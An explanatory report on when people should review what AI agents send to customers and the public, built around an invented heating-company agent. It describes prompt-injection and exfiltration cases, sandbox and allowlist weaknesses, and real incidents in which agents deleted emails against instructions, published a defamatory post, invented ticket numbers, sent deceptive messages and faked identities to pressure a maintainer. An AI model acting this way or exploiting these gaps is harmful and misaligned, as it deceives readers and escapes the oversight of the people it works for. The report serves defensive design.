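# Human review of what AI agents write to people: emails, customer content and recommendations

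## What agents send to people, and two ways to limit the harm

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, using software tools. Companies connect agents to customer records, payment systems, mailboxes and websites, and some of what the agents produce is text for people, such as replies to complaints, help pages and advice about what to buy. In human review, a person reads this text and approves, corrects or stops it. Review works alongside technical limits on the agent, such as a list of the files it may open or a cap on the money it may move. The technical limits restrict what the agent itself can do, while review addresses the harm that can follow when a reader believes a message and acts on it.

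### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes an agent as at least one generative model combined with "scaffolding" software. The software gives the model tools and leaves it some discretion over which to use.

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. In Anthropic's example, an agent given photos of receipts from a business trip transcribes each one, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap, the agent may pause, without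 a script telling it to, and ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again.

Without tools, the same model could read the receipts but not file them. To act, it issues a tool call, a structured request that gives a program the name of an action and the values needed to carry it out. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, shows a customer-support agent with a tool called "cancel_order" that takes a single value, the order number. An agent can send an email the same way, by calling a mail program with a recipient, a subject and a body, which can contain any text.

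Agents that read outside material are also open to prompt injection, in which the material contains hidden instructions that the agent follows as if its user had given them. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox where one email contains instructions to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to the way developers assemble the model's input, which generally combines trusted instructions and outside data into one text without clearly separating them. One of the attacks that NIST's staff built harms the people who open the agent's emails. It makes the agent email everyone the user is due to meet, addressing them by name, with a link that purports to lead to meeting notes.

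Developers have made these attacks much harder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its defences. A support agent that reads whatever the public sends it gives attackers many attempts. Agents can also send wrong messages without being attacked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in four other countries warn, in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), that a language model may invent something plausible to fill a gap in its knowledge, often without any sign in the text that it has done so.

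### A heating company's agent

The running example is an invented heating company. Its support agent can refund a customer up to $100, email customers, edit the help pages on the company's website, and advise customers whether to repair or replace a boiler.

A customer writes that her boiler has shut itself off twice since a $60 repair visit. An AI agent looks up her account and the manual for her model. It refunds the $60 and emails her to say so. The email also tells her that, because the boiler is fourteen years old, it would be better to replace it than repair it again. The agent then adds a paragraph about her error code to a help page, since other people have asked about the same code.

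Leaving the refund aside, that is three kinds of output:

- An **email** goes to a named person, who will read it as the company's answer to her own situation.
- **Customer content** goes to many readers whom the agent knows nothing about. Here it is the help page.
- A **recommendation** is meant to steer someone's decision, in this case whether to buy a new boiler.

These three categories overlap. Emails and customer content differ in their audience, but a recommendation is defined by its purpose, so it can appear in either of them (here it came in the email). The distinction is still useful because mistakes in each category cause harm in different ways. A wrong email misleads one household, while a wrong help page misleads everyone who looks up the error code until somebody fixes the page. A wrong recommendation causes a loss when the customer acts on it, perhaps weeks later and with her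 own money.

European law partly makes this distinction too. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the EU AI Act lists content, recommendations and decisions as separate outputs of an AI system. The refund belongs with the decisions, because the money moves whether or not anyone reads the message.

The person at risk is often someone with no control over the agent. In Anthropic's products, the user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might let the agent read a calendar without asking but require approval for every invitation it sends. The people who receive the invitations have no such settings, and neither does a reader of the heating company's help page. When NIST asks how developers manage the risks of an agent's interactions with others, it lists "humans who are not using the AI agent system directly" as a separate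 group.

Messages to customers seem to be a small part of what agents currently do. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and customer service for no more than a few percent. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. These figures come from one provider, Claude classified the actions, and some of them may have been simulations.

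### Restricting the agent, or judging what it proposes

Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. It calls the damage the blast radius, meaning the most damage an agent could do before something outside the agent stops it. Anthropic describes two ways to cap it. A person can supervise what the agent does, or engineers can restrict what it can do.

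Restriction relies on infrastructure controls, which are limits that software outside the model enforces. These controls give the same answer to the same request every time, whereas training changes what a model tends to do and leaves some chance that it will do otherwise. The heating company's $100 ceiling is an example of such a control. The payment program refuses any tool call for more than $100, however the request came about. If it also refused more than 30 refunds a day, the company would know in advance that it could pay out at most $3,000 in refunds a day.

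Now suppose that the agent goes wrong and tries to refund a customer $5,000. The payment program refuses, and no money moves.

Suppose instead that the agent emails the customer to say that the company has approved a refund of $5,000. The mail program sends it because the recipient is a real customer, the agent has permission to write to customers, and there is no payment for the ceiling to block. The company now has to honour a promise it never meant to make, or argue about it. The same program would send an email telling a customer that her boiler is safe to keep running when it has a dangerous fault.

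A text filter might catch the promise, at least if the sum is written in figures. The sentence about safety is harder to catch because it contains no forbidden word or number, and the same sentence would be correct for the house next door, where the boiler is fine. Whether it is true here depends on the condition of this boiler, which the mail program can't inspect. The $100 ceiling also doesn't measure the size of the harm, which in this case could be an injury.

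Somebody who knows boilers could look at the service record and see that the email is wrong, which is why it makes sense to have a person judge what the agent proposes. But that person may still miss the error. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long-form text often has no single correct answer to check it against, and that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Reviewers also pay less attention when they have many approvals to get through.

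A company can also have a second model check what the agent writes. OpenAI's guide calls automatic checks of this kind "guardrails" and keeps them separate from human review. A guardrail that runs on a model can misjudge a text just as the agent can, so it is not an infrastructure control in the sense used here. Anthropic says that all probabilistic defences miss something.

So the heating company, like anyone who lets an agent write to people, has to work out which risks software can limit and how people should handle the rest.

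### Before, during or after

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for putting a person into the process, and it covers several quite different jobs. Baum and Laux sort them by cause and effect. Their test, roughly, is what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect without the person, the person is a gate. If the output takes effect by default and the person can only prevent or change it, the person is a switch. Applied to messages, and with review after the event added, the test gives this:

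| When the person reviews | If the reviewer does nothing | What the reviewer can still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before release | The message stays unsent | This message |
| Supervision with the power to interrupt | The message goes out | This message, until it goes out |
| Review afterwards | The message has already gone out | Later messages, and any correction |

**Approval before release** needs a review gate, a point at which the software holds an output until a person approves, edits or rejects it. In OpenAI's guide, the developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the software records the request instead of carrying it out, and saves the state of the run. Once someone approves or rejects the request, perhaps hours later, the same run resumes. The heating company could mark its email tool this way, but a customer with no heating in January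 would then have to wait for a reviewer before getting an answer.

**Supervision with the power to interrupt** can look much the same as approval on a screen. Baum and Laux cite an older scale of automation, on which a computer that acts if the human approves ranks one level below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. They argue that this small step gives the person a different kind of role. Suppose the heating company's mail program shows each email to a supervisor for ten minutes and then sends it unless she objects. If she is at lunch, the email goes out, whereas an approval rule would have held it.

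Interruption suits long tasks better than short ones. Anthropic found that people new to its coding agent interrupted it in about 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in around 9% but also let it run without step-by-step approval more often. Anthropic reads this as a shift towards active monitoring, which is a plausible way to supervise an agent that works for half an hour on unreleased code. When an agent sends an email, a person has almost no time to step in unless the software builds in a delay.

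**Review afterwards** is the job of the tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), who read records of students' chats with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. In Baum and Laux's terms, this sort of review acts on the system's future behaviour. The heating company can restore the old version of a help page and write again to the customer whose boiler it called safe, but it cannot undo what she did in the meantime. Baum and Laux say that elapsed time is not what matters. If the company held the day's emails until an evening check, the reviewer could still stop a bad one hours after the agent wrote it.

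Timing also affects what the reviewer sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who approves an agent's plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later step. For example, a reviewer could reasonably approve the plan "Reply about the error code and offer a refund" without knowing that the agent will tell the customer the boiler is safe.

Published advice on which of these a company should use for messages is rather coarse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists sending emails, deleting files and making purchases as irreversible actions that always warrant approval. Taken literally, that sends every appointment reminder to a reviewer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend all three timings and keep prior approval for high-impact "actions or outputs". They say the system's designers or operators, never the agent,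 should decide when approval is necessary. Their examples of serious errors are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records, which gives a heating company little help with its emails. Reversibility doesn't determine which emails need approval either, because neither an appointment reminder nor an assurance that a boiler is safe can be unsent, and only its content makes the assurance more dangerous.

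## What infrastructure controls can guarantee about a message

An email from the heating company's agent has to pass through a mail program, just as a refund has to pass through a payment program. The company can put fixed checks at these points and around the agent as a whole. How much a check can guarantee about a message depends on what information the check has.

### Permissions, sandboxes, allowlists and caps

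The simplest check is a permission. When an agent calls a tool, the program behind the tool looks up whether that agent may perform that operation on that object, and then carries out the call or refuses it. For example, the heating company could let its agent write only to customers with an open case. Permissions can also separate kinds of access. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without the right to delete.

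Permissions fail when they are broader than the task. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports that in earlier tests, with no attacker involved, agents stayed within the least authority they needed in under 15% of requests. The paper attributes this to broad tools being easier to call. A narrow tool requires the agent to name a folder or an account, while a broad one requires little or no input. If the heating company gives its agent both "email this customer" and "email everyone with this boiler", the agent may use the second when the first would do.

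An agent with permission to edit a file can also edit the wrong part of it. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared ways for an agent to specify where in a file a change belongs. When a file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that had to quote the text being replaced exactly failed when the text no longer matched. Althoubi's files were Python code, but an agent that edits a help page by position could similarly put its advice under the wrong error code.

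A sandbox is a closed environment in which the agent's programs run. When a program tries to open a file or a network connection, software outside the agent blocks the request if the sandbox doesn't allow it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sandbox allows reading, allows writing inside the project folder and denies network access by default. Anthropic says this cut permission prompts by 84%.

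Infrastructure controls can guarantee that an email won't leak a file the agent had no way to open. An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why a company would want this. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions but also told it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, defences that look for instructions at odds with the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only controls on the environment could have stopped it, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing request.

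Sandboxes can also fail. A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to follow the link before it checks the file's location. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. Even a perfect sandbox doesn't protect anything inside it, including the customer records that the heating company's agent needs for its replies.

An allowlist blocks outgoing connections from the sandbox to any network destination that isn't on the list. In its May 2026 account of containment, Anthropic describes how this failed to protect a user's files in Claude Cowork. The list had to include the address of Anthropic's own service, because the product can't run without it. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload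 them to Anthropic's file storage. The sandbox worked as designed and allowed the upload because the destination was on the list, so the files ended up in the attacker's account.

Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because approving a domain approves every function the agent can reach through it. Anthropic fixed this with a program that passes a request to the service only if the request carries that session's token, so the attacker's key no longer works. The heating company's mail server is in a similar position, since it has to be on the allowlist, so anything the agent can write in an email can leave through it.

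To enforce a cap on rate or spending, a program has to keep a running total and refuse any call that would push it past the limit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists rate and cost limits among the usual parts of the software around a working agent. The protection depends on what the total covers. With limits of $100 per refund and 30 refunds a day, the agent could still pay the same customer $100 thirty times in a day, unless the program also caps the total for each customer.

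A cap of 200 emails a day would limit how many households the agent could mislead by email before someone noticed. But it would apply equally to an appointment reminder and a false assurance about gas safety. A cap on edits to help pages would not limit how many people read each edit.

### Tracking where the data came from

These checks look at a request when it arrives. Data-flow tracking also records where the data in the request came from, mainly to defend against prompt injection. *SPA* (2026) explains that an injected instruction can change which tools the agent calls and in what order, or put the attacker's values into an otherwise legitimate call, for example by swapping the recipient of an email.

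*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual labels. One label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and another marks it as public or secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) sets out how a basic tracker passes them on:

1. Each message or tool result enters the conversation with a label.
2. The software combines this label with the label of the conversation so far and keeps the stricter result.
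3. When the model issues a tool call, the call and all its values take on the conversation's label.
4. A fixed policy then allows or refuses the call according to the label.

When a customer emails the heating company, her message is labeled untrusted because it comes from outside. The label then carries over to the rest of the conversation, including the agent's reply, so a policy that keeps untrusted data out of emails would block every reply to a customer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* acknowledges that passing on labels this way may be overly conservative. The company could loosen the policy by having the mail program take the address from the customer's record rather than from the agent, and accepting the body of the email whatever its label. This would protect the recipient's address but not the text.

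Secrecy labels work better. They let the software refuse to send this customer anything from a conversation in which the agent has opened another household's account. This would block some harmless emails, but it would also stop any data the agent read in that account from reaching her through this conversation.

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's steps, so that the text can't change the plan. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that protecting actions in this way doesn't stop attacks whose payload is text, such as a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary. According to that paper, CaMeL's designers explicitly say that stopping such attacks is not a goal.

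Suppose the customer attaches a manual she found online, and an attacker has doctored it to say that her error code is harmless. The agent plans to read the attachment, summarise it and email her the summary. Every step runs as planned, with the tools and recipient unchanged, but the email tells her that a dangerous fault is harmless.

*Adaptive Evaluation* also discusses tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the action, such as adding a calendar entry for a meeting requested in an email. CaMeL asks the user to approve such actions. As the paper notes, the attacker can then try to deceive the user, and the requests lead to approval fatigue.

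### What a monitor can enforce

More controls of the same kind would not make the doctored summary detectable. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) explains why, with a general result about which rules a monitor can enforce by observing a program's steps and stopping the program before it takes a step that would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way.

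Call the sequence of steps a run, and write $\hat P(\sigma)$ if the run $\sigma$ obeys the rule. Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce the rule only if three conditions hold:

- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs that the program might have made.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it: $\neg\hat P(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall\sigma\,\neg\hat P(\tau\sigma)$.
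- Every run that breaks the rule has already done so after a finite number of steps: $\neg\hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i\,\neg\hat P(\sigma[..i])$.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, using "safety" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. Each requires that some bad thing never happens, and if it does, one can identify the step where it happened.

Schneider's first example is the rule that a program must not send a message after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this with only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state and blocks all sending. The heating company's rule about other households' accounts has the same form. Schneider also gives the example of a shop that takes a customer's payment. A monitor can prevent the shop from doing anything else before it delivers, but it can't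 make the shop deliver, because the shop may do nothing. Similarly, no monitor can guarantee that every customer who writes to the heating company gets an answer.

A deadline makes a breach visible once time runs out, but it doesn't make the rule enforceable, because a monitor can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes steps that a monitor can prevent from steps that it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login, but it can't enforce a rule that every request must be followed by a delivery within three time units.

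Likewise, the company's software can only observe a customer's complaint. It could usefully respond by holding all further emails about the same error code. But the software's steps don't include what the customer believed when she read the first email, or whether she left the boiler running.

Suppose two customers have identical records, but only one has a safe boiler. The agent goes through the same steps for both and tells both that their boilers are safe. A monitor that works from those steps has to treat the two emails alike, so it either lets the dangerous one through or blocks the correct one. Combining monitors doesn't help if none of them has information that distinguishes the two cases. Schneider shows that combined monitors enforce all their separate rules and nothing more.

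The heating company could still block both emails. Schneider notes that monitors against information leaks enforce a stricter rule than the one people want, which may also forbid harmless runs. The company could guarantee that its agent never sends a false assurance about safety by letting it send only a few fixed texts, none of which mentions safety. The agent then couldn't answer the customer who asks whether she may turn her boiler back on. If the company wants the agent to answer such questions in its own words, it has to give up the guarantee.

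### One email, taken apart

Suppose the agent writes to the customer whose boiler keeps shutting off. The email says that her $60 refund is on its way, that the warranty on her boiler ended in March, and that a new boiler costs $3,200 including installation. It adds that she can go on using the old one until the installer comes. A brochure is attached, and there is a link for booking a visit. The properties of this email fall into three groups:

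| What the company wants to check | What the check needs |
| --- | --- |
| Recipient, attachment, link, number of emails sent | The message and its delivery details, with a fixed list or a count |
| Refund, price, warranty date | The company's records |
| What the email leaves out, its tone, what the customer will infer | A person's judgement |

The checks in the first group can be exact. The mail program can verify that the attachment is the approved brochure, that the link leads to the company's own website, and that the agent hasn't reached its daily email limit.

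Even here, a check may need more than the message. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent sends a slide deck to exactly the group its user named. In the log this looks like routine internal email, but the group includes an outside address, which can be found only by looking up the members. In two of the paper's test environments, a language model that read only the agent's log caught 53% of the confirmed harms. Together with a second model that inspected the files and accounts the agent had left behind, it caught 94%. Both models judged after the event, so the figures don't measure fixed checks, but they suggest that much of the evidence lies outside the log.

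For the second group, a check can be no more reliable than the record it uses. Althoubi tested similar checks on 9,930 commands of the kind agents type into a computer. Checking whether a command was well formed and whether the program it named existed caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. Also comparing the command's options with the program's help text raised detection to 95.8% but rejected 10% of the valid commands. All 198 false alarms came from genuine options missing from the list extracted from the help text.

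The heating company's records will have gaps too. Its warranty file may list the warranty as ended in March but omit the separate guarantee on the recent $60 repair. Prices are easier to control, because the company could have the mail program insert the figure from the price list so that the agent never types it. The figure would then match the list, but the agent could still add that it is less than the customer would spend on repairs.

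Software has nothing to look up for the third group. Every sentence about money in the email could be true, and the customer might still pay for a new boiler because nobody told her that the next repair visit would be free. "You can go on using the old one" may lead her to think that someone has checked it. Software can catch omissions that somebody anticipated, for instance by refusing any email about this error code that lacks a standard paragraph on gas safety, but it can't list everything a particular customer needs to know.

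Althoubi states that his verifier checks only whether the agent can carry out the action as written, not whether the intended change is correct. Someone reviewing this email has to ask whether it is the right thing to tell her.

### Meaning and authority

Two papers from 2026 describe the limits of fixed rules differently. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) separates lexical threats from semantic ones. A lexical threat, such as a command that deletes every file on a computer, has a recognisable signature. With a semantic threat, the harmful action looks the same as a harmless one. An engineer and a thief may type the same command to read a stored password, so no rule based on the command's text can tell them apart.

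Yang tested this on 189 agent actions. An existing set of 170 rules gave the right verdict on 48% of them. Yang then wrote more rules, knowing which families of threat to expect, and accuracy rose to 56%. Accuracy did not change in three categories (databases, monitoring and software packages). Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, judged the same actions and was right on 85% overall and on 78–86% in those three categories.

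Yang claims that writing more rules can't improve accuracy on semantic threats, but the new rules did raise it in two of the five categories Yang labels as semantic, from 52% to 65% for network traffic and from 36% to 48% for the systems that build and release software. With 189 actions spread over eight categories, a change of a few points may reflect a single case. None of the categories covers messages to people, so the percentages can't be applied to emails.

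The boundary is also poorly described as one of meaning, because what software can catch depends on whether it can reliably look up the deciding fact. Yang's examples of semantic threats include the abuse of an approved network address, which is what happened in Claude Cowork. Anthropic closed that hole with a fixed rule based on whose key the request carried, which the destination didn't reveal. Similarly, a wrong price of "$2,300" looks as ordinary as the correct "$3,200", but a program with the price list can tell which is right.

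For the rest, a language model can help pick out suspicious messages, but it offers no guarantee. In Yang's test, even the best model misjudged about one action in seven and let through 4.6% of the dangerous ones.

Li and Zhao distinguish harm by content from harm by action. Content harm, they argue, depends on the output alone, because disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it. Action harm depends on authority. An action $a$ exceeds its authority when $\text{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$, where $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority it uses and $A$ is what the user granted. Whether the instruction came from the user or an attacker can also matter. Since the output doesn't contain these facts, Li and Zhao want software outside the model to check each action against what the user granted.

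The payment ceiling couldn't stop the email falsely telling a customer that the company has approved a $5,000 refund. That false promise fits better as an action than as content harm in their sense, because the same sentence would be fine if a manager had approved the refund. The agent may commit the company to only $100 and has purported to commit it to $5,000. But the software checks the tool call, "send this email", which the agent is allowed to make, and the commitment is somewhere in the body. The company could require every refund promise to go through the refund program, which would then write the sentence itself. That would help with honest mistakes where the refund sentence normally goes, but the agent could still make a promise elsewhere in the email.

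The assurance that a boiler is safe fits even less well. The agent is allowed to advise the customer and may not have been following an attacker's instructions, and neither the text nor the agent's permissions show the condition of her boiler. Li and Zhao list the boundary between content and action as an open problem. Advice to customers seems to fall on that boundary, because whether it is harmful depends on the reader's situation as well as the words.

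### What software can guarantee about the review

If a person needs to judge some properties of a message, the company can at least make sure that someone gets the chance. Telling the agent to ask first doesn't ensure this. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to, but it deleted hundreds of emails anyway.

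Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (2026) quotes her explanation that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the agent's working text and lost her instruction in the process. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. Afterwards the agent told her that it had saved a hard rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. That rule, like her original instruction, was only text for the model to read. If the mail account had refused deletions from the agent, the agent couldn't have deleted her emails even after losing her instruction.

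The heating company can build its review gate in the same spirit, around an agent that can only write drafts:

1. The agent's mail tool saves a draft. The agent has no password or key for the mail server.
2. A separate program, the queue, holds the key. It shows the draft to a reviewer, who logs in with an account that the agent can't use.
3. When the reviewer approves the draft, the queue stores a digital fingerprint of the recipients, subject, body and attachments.
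4. Just before sending, the queue computes the fingerprint again. If anything has changed, the approval is void and the draft goes back to the reviewer.

The first two steps follow a principle Anthropic applies in Claude Cowork, where credentials stay on the user's computer and never enter the closed environment in which the agent's code runs. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) likewise treats the approval channel as part of the trusted software that an attacker must not control. The strongest attacker in the paper has complete control of the model and may flood the reviewer with requests. In the heating company's design, that attacker could fill the queue with drafts but couldn't send one without approval.

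Without the fourth step, the agent could rewrite a harmless draft after a reviewer approved it and before it was sent. If the reviewer corrects a sentence, she approves the corrected version, and the queue stores a new fingerprint.

In Schneider's terms, the rule is "no sending of a message before someone has approved that same message", which a monitor can enforce. Schneider adds that, in practice, the monitored program must not be able to tamper with the monitor, and the rule must cover every way of sending a message. The heating company's agent might also reach customers through the note in a calendar invitation, the reference line of a refund or an edit to a help page. If these bypass the queue, the guarantee covers only the emails.

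The gate also has to come before anything takes effect. Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code in which a project's files could run code before the user had said whether they trusted the project. The heating company would make the same mistake if a help page went live as soon as the agent saved it, while the reviewer was still reading the draft.

A message's recipients and the content it links to can change after approval, even if nobody edits the draft. If the draft is addressed to a group, someone may join the group before it is sent, so the fingerprint should cover the individual addresses. A linked page can also change without the link changing, and the fingerprint won't detect that.

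The queue can't make a reviewer answer in time, for the same reason that no monitor can enforce a deadline. The company can choose what happens to a draft that nobody has looked at by evening, but if it lets the draft go out, it gives up approval before release. The queue also can't make a reviewer read the draft. It can record that she had the email open for forty seconds before she approved it, but not whether she wondered if anyone had checked the boiler.

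## How a message does harm through its reader

Suppose a reviewer approves the email telling a customer that she can keep using her boiler until the installer comes. The email harms her only if she believes it and leaves the boiler running, and the boiler has a dangerous fault. If the boiler leaks carbon monoxide, everyone asleep in the house is at risk, including people who never saw the email.

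### From text to harm

The further events get along this chain, the less the company can observe and undo:

| What happens | What the company can observe | What the company can still undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer reads the email | That the mail server accepted it, and perhaps that she opened it | Usually nothing in her inbox, but it can send a correction |
| She believes it, or starts to expect something | Only what she writes back | The belief, if she reads the correction and trusts it |
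| She acts on it | Only actions that involve the company, such as booking an installation | A booking or a payment, but not a night with the boiler running |
| Her action affects other people | Usually nothing until somebody complains | Very little, though it can pay compensation |

A message that leads a customer to expect money can harm her as much as one that misinforms her about her boiler. If she reads that she will get a $5,000 refund, she may order a new boiler from another firm that evening. If the heating company withdraws the promise the next morning, she still owes the other firm for the boiler.

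Deleting a message doesn't reverse what readers have already done because of it. If a company removes a wrong paragraph from its help page, it protects later visitors. But a man who has already reset his boiler as the page instructed has no reason to look at it again, and the company doesn't know who he is. The company can't take back an email, but it has a list of the recipients and can write to them again. In both cases the correction is a second message, and it helps only if the same reader sees it, believes it and still has time to act differently.

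### Damaged reputations and false information

A message can harm someone other than its reader. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the chart-drawing software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent that used the name MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), the agent then researched him and published a blog post that accused him of bias and "gatekeeping" and made claims he disputes.

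The post could hurt Shambaugh only through how other people reacted to it. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series on his blog, The Shamblog, reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. This generally happened where someone had linked directly to the agent's post rather than to his account or the full discussion. The figure is an impression, since he didn't survey the comments systematically. He thinks the agent won support because the post was well written and nobody has time to check every claim they read.

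The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously. In a statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator said they had told the agent to blog frequently about its work and hadn't reviewed this post before it went up. The agent ran in a sandbox with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking but didn't protect Shambaugh. Nobody has verified the operator's statement. Shambaugh thinks the agent was acting autonomously when it published the post, because it did so eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, but he notes that somebody may still have told it to retaliate.

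The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and printed quotations that Shambaugh had never written. He guesses that the authors asked a chatbot for quotes, and that it made some up because his blog blocks AI systems. Ars Technica admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and the reporter apologised. The false quotations reached readers even though the AI's text had passed through a person first.

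Ars Technica withdrew the article, but an archived copy remained available, and Shambaugh linked to it to show what had happened. The withdrawal notice said that the story "did not meet our standards" without giving the specific reason, and The Shamblog reports that some people mistakenly concluded that the account of the agent's attack was wrong. A heating company that writes "please disregard our earlier email" could cause similar confusion, since the customer may not know whether this refers to the refund or the boiler.

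*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which collects reports of AI misbehaviour from the social network X, describes a case closer to customer service. A user had submitted edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, through the chatbot Grok. Over several months, Grok told the user about ticket numbers, review times of 48 to 72 hours and human teams handling the edits, none of which existed. Anyone who believed this would have kept waiting instead of looking for a real person to ask. Grok was also the user's only source of information about the review, so each false answer made the others harder to detect.

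Some statements are false only because of what the sender has told other people. In March 2026, a reporter at Semafor received a pitch from Gaskell, an AI agent promoting a technology event. The reporter asked and learned that the agent had offered the same "exclusive" to other reporters. A reviewer who read only one of these pitches could not have found anything wrong with it. The agent refused to say whom else it had contacted, but when the reporter asked for its raw logs, it handed over the other reporters' names and some of their emails without giving them a chance to object. The student behind the project said that the agents don't know the difference between public and private conversation.

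### Unwanted contact and pressure

Unwanted contact can do harm even when every message is true and polite. The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, a project that gives AI agents computers, a group chat and an open-ended goal. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was "Do random acts of kindness," according to a reconstruction by the programmer Simon Willison. One agent emailed its thanks to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who was furious. According to the project's summary, quoted in It's FOSS's "F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious", the agents had interpreted the goal as "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, also complained.

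One such email takes a minute of its recipient's time and causes some irritation. The harm comes from the number of emails sent, which a reviewer looking at a single thank-you note would not see. A cap would limit that number, but somebody would still have to decide whether the campaign is a good idea.

Pressure is harder for software to recognise. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents had taken sustained action towards real people and organisations during a test of their hacking abilities. The testers had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Some agents sent deceptive messages to members of the public, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). One also invented online identities to press a software maintainer into accepting a harmful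 change, but the maintainer refused.

Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute's finding that the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, caused no real-world harm. The institute also saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The case shows that agents can try to pressure people, but not that they often do so or succeed. The invented identities are worrying because people reasonably give more weight to a view when several others seem to share it, and an agent can invent those supporters with almost no effort.

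### How persuasive AI text is

These incidents don't show how readily readers in general believe what an AI system writes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 paid participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them of it. The chat typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about something neutral.

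The table shows the effect of each group of human persuaders relative to the control chat, and how much larger the AI models' effect was, both in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
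| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Of the 56 debaters, 43 came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

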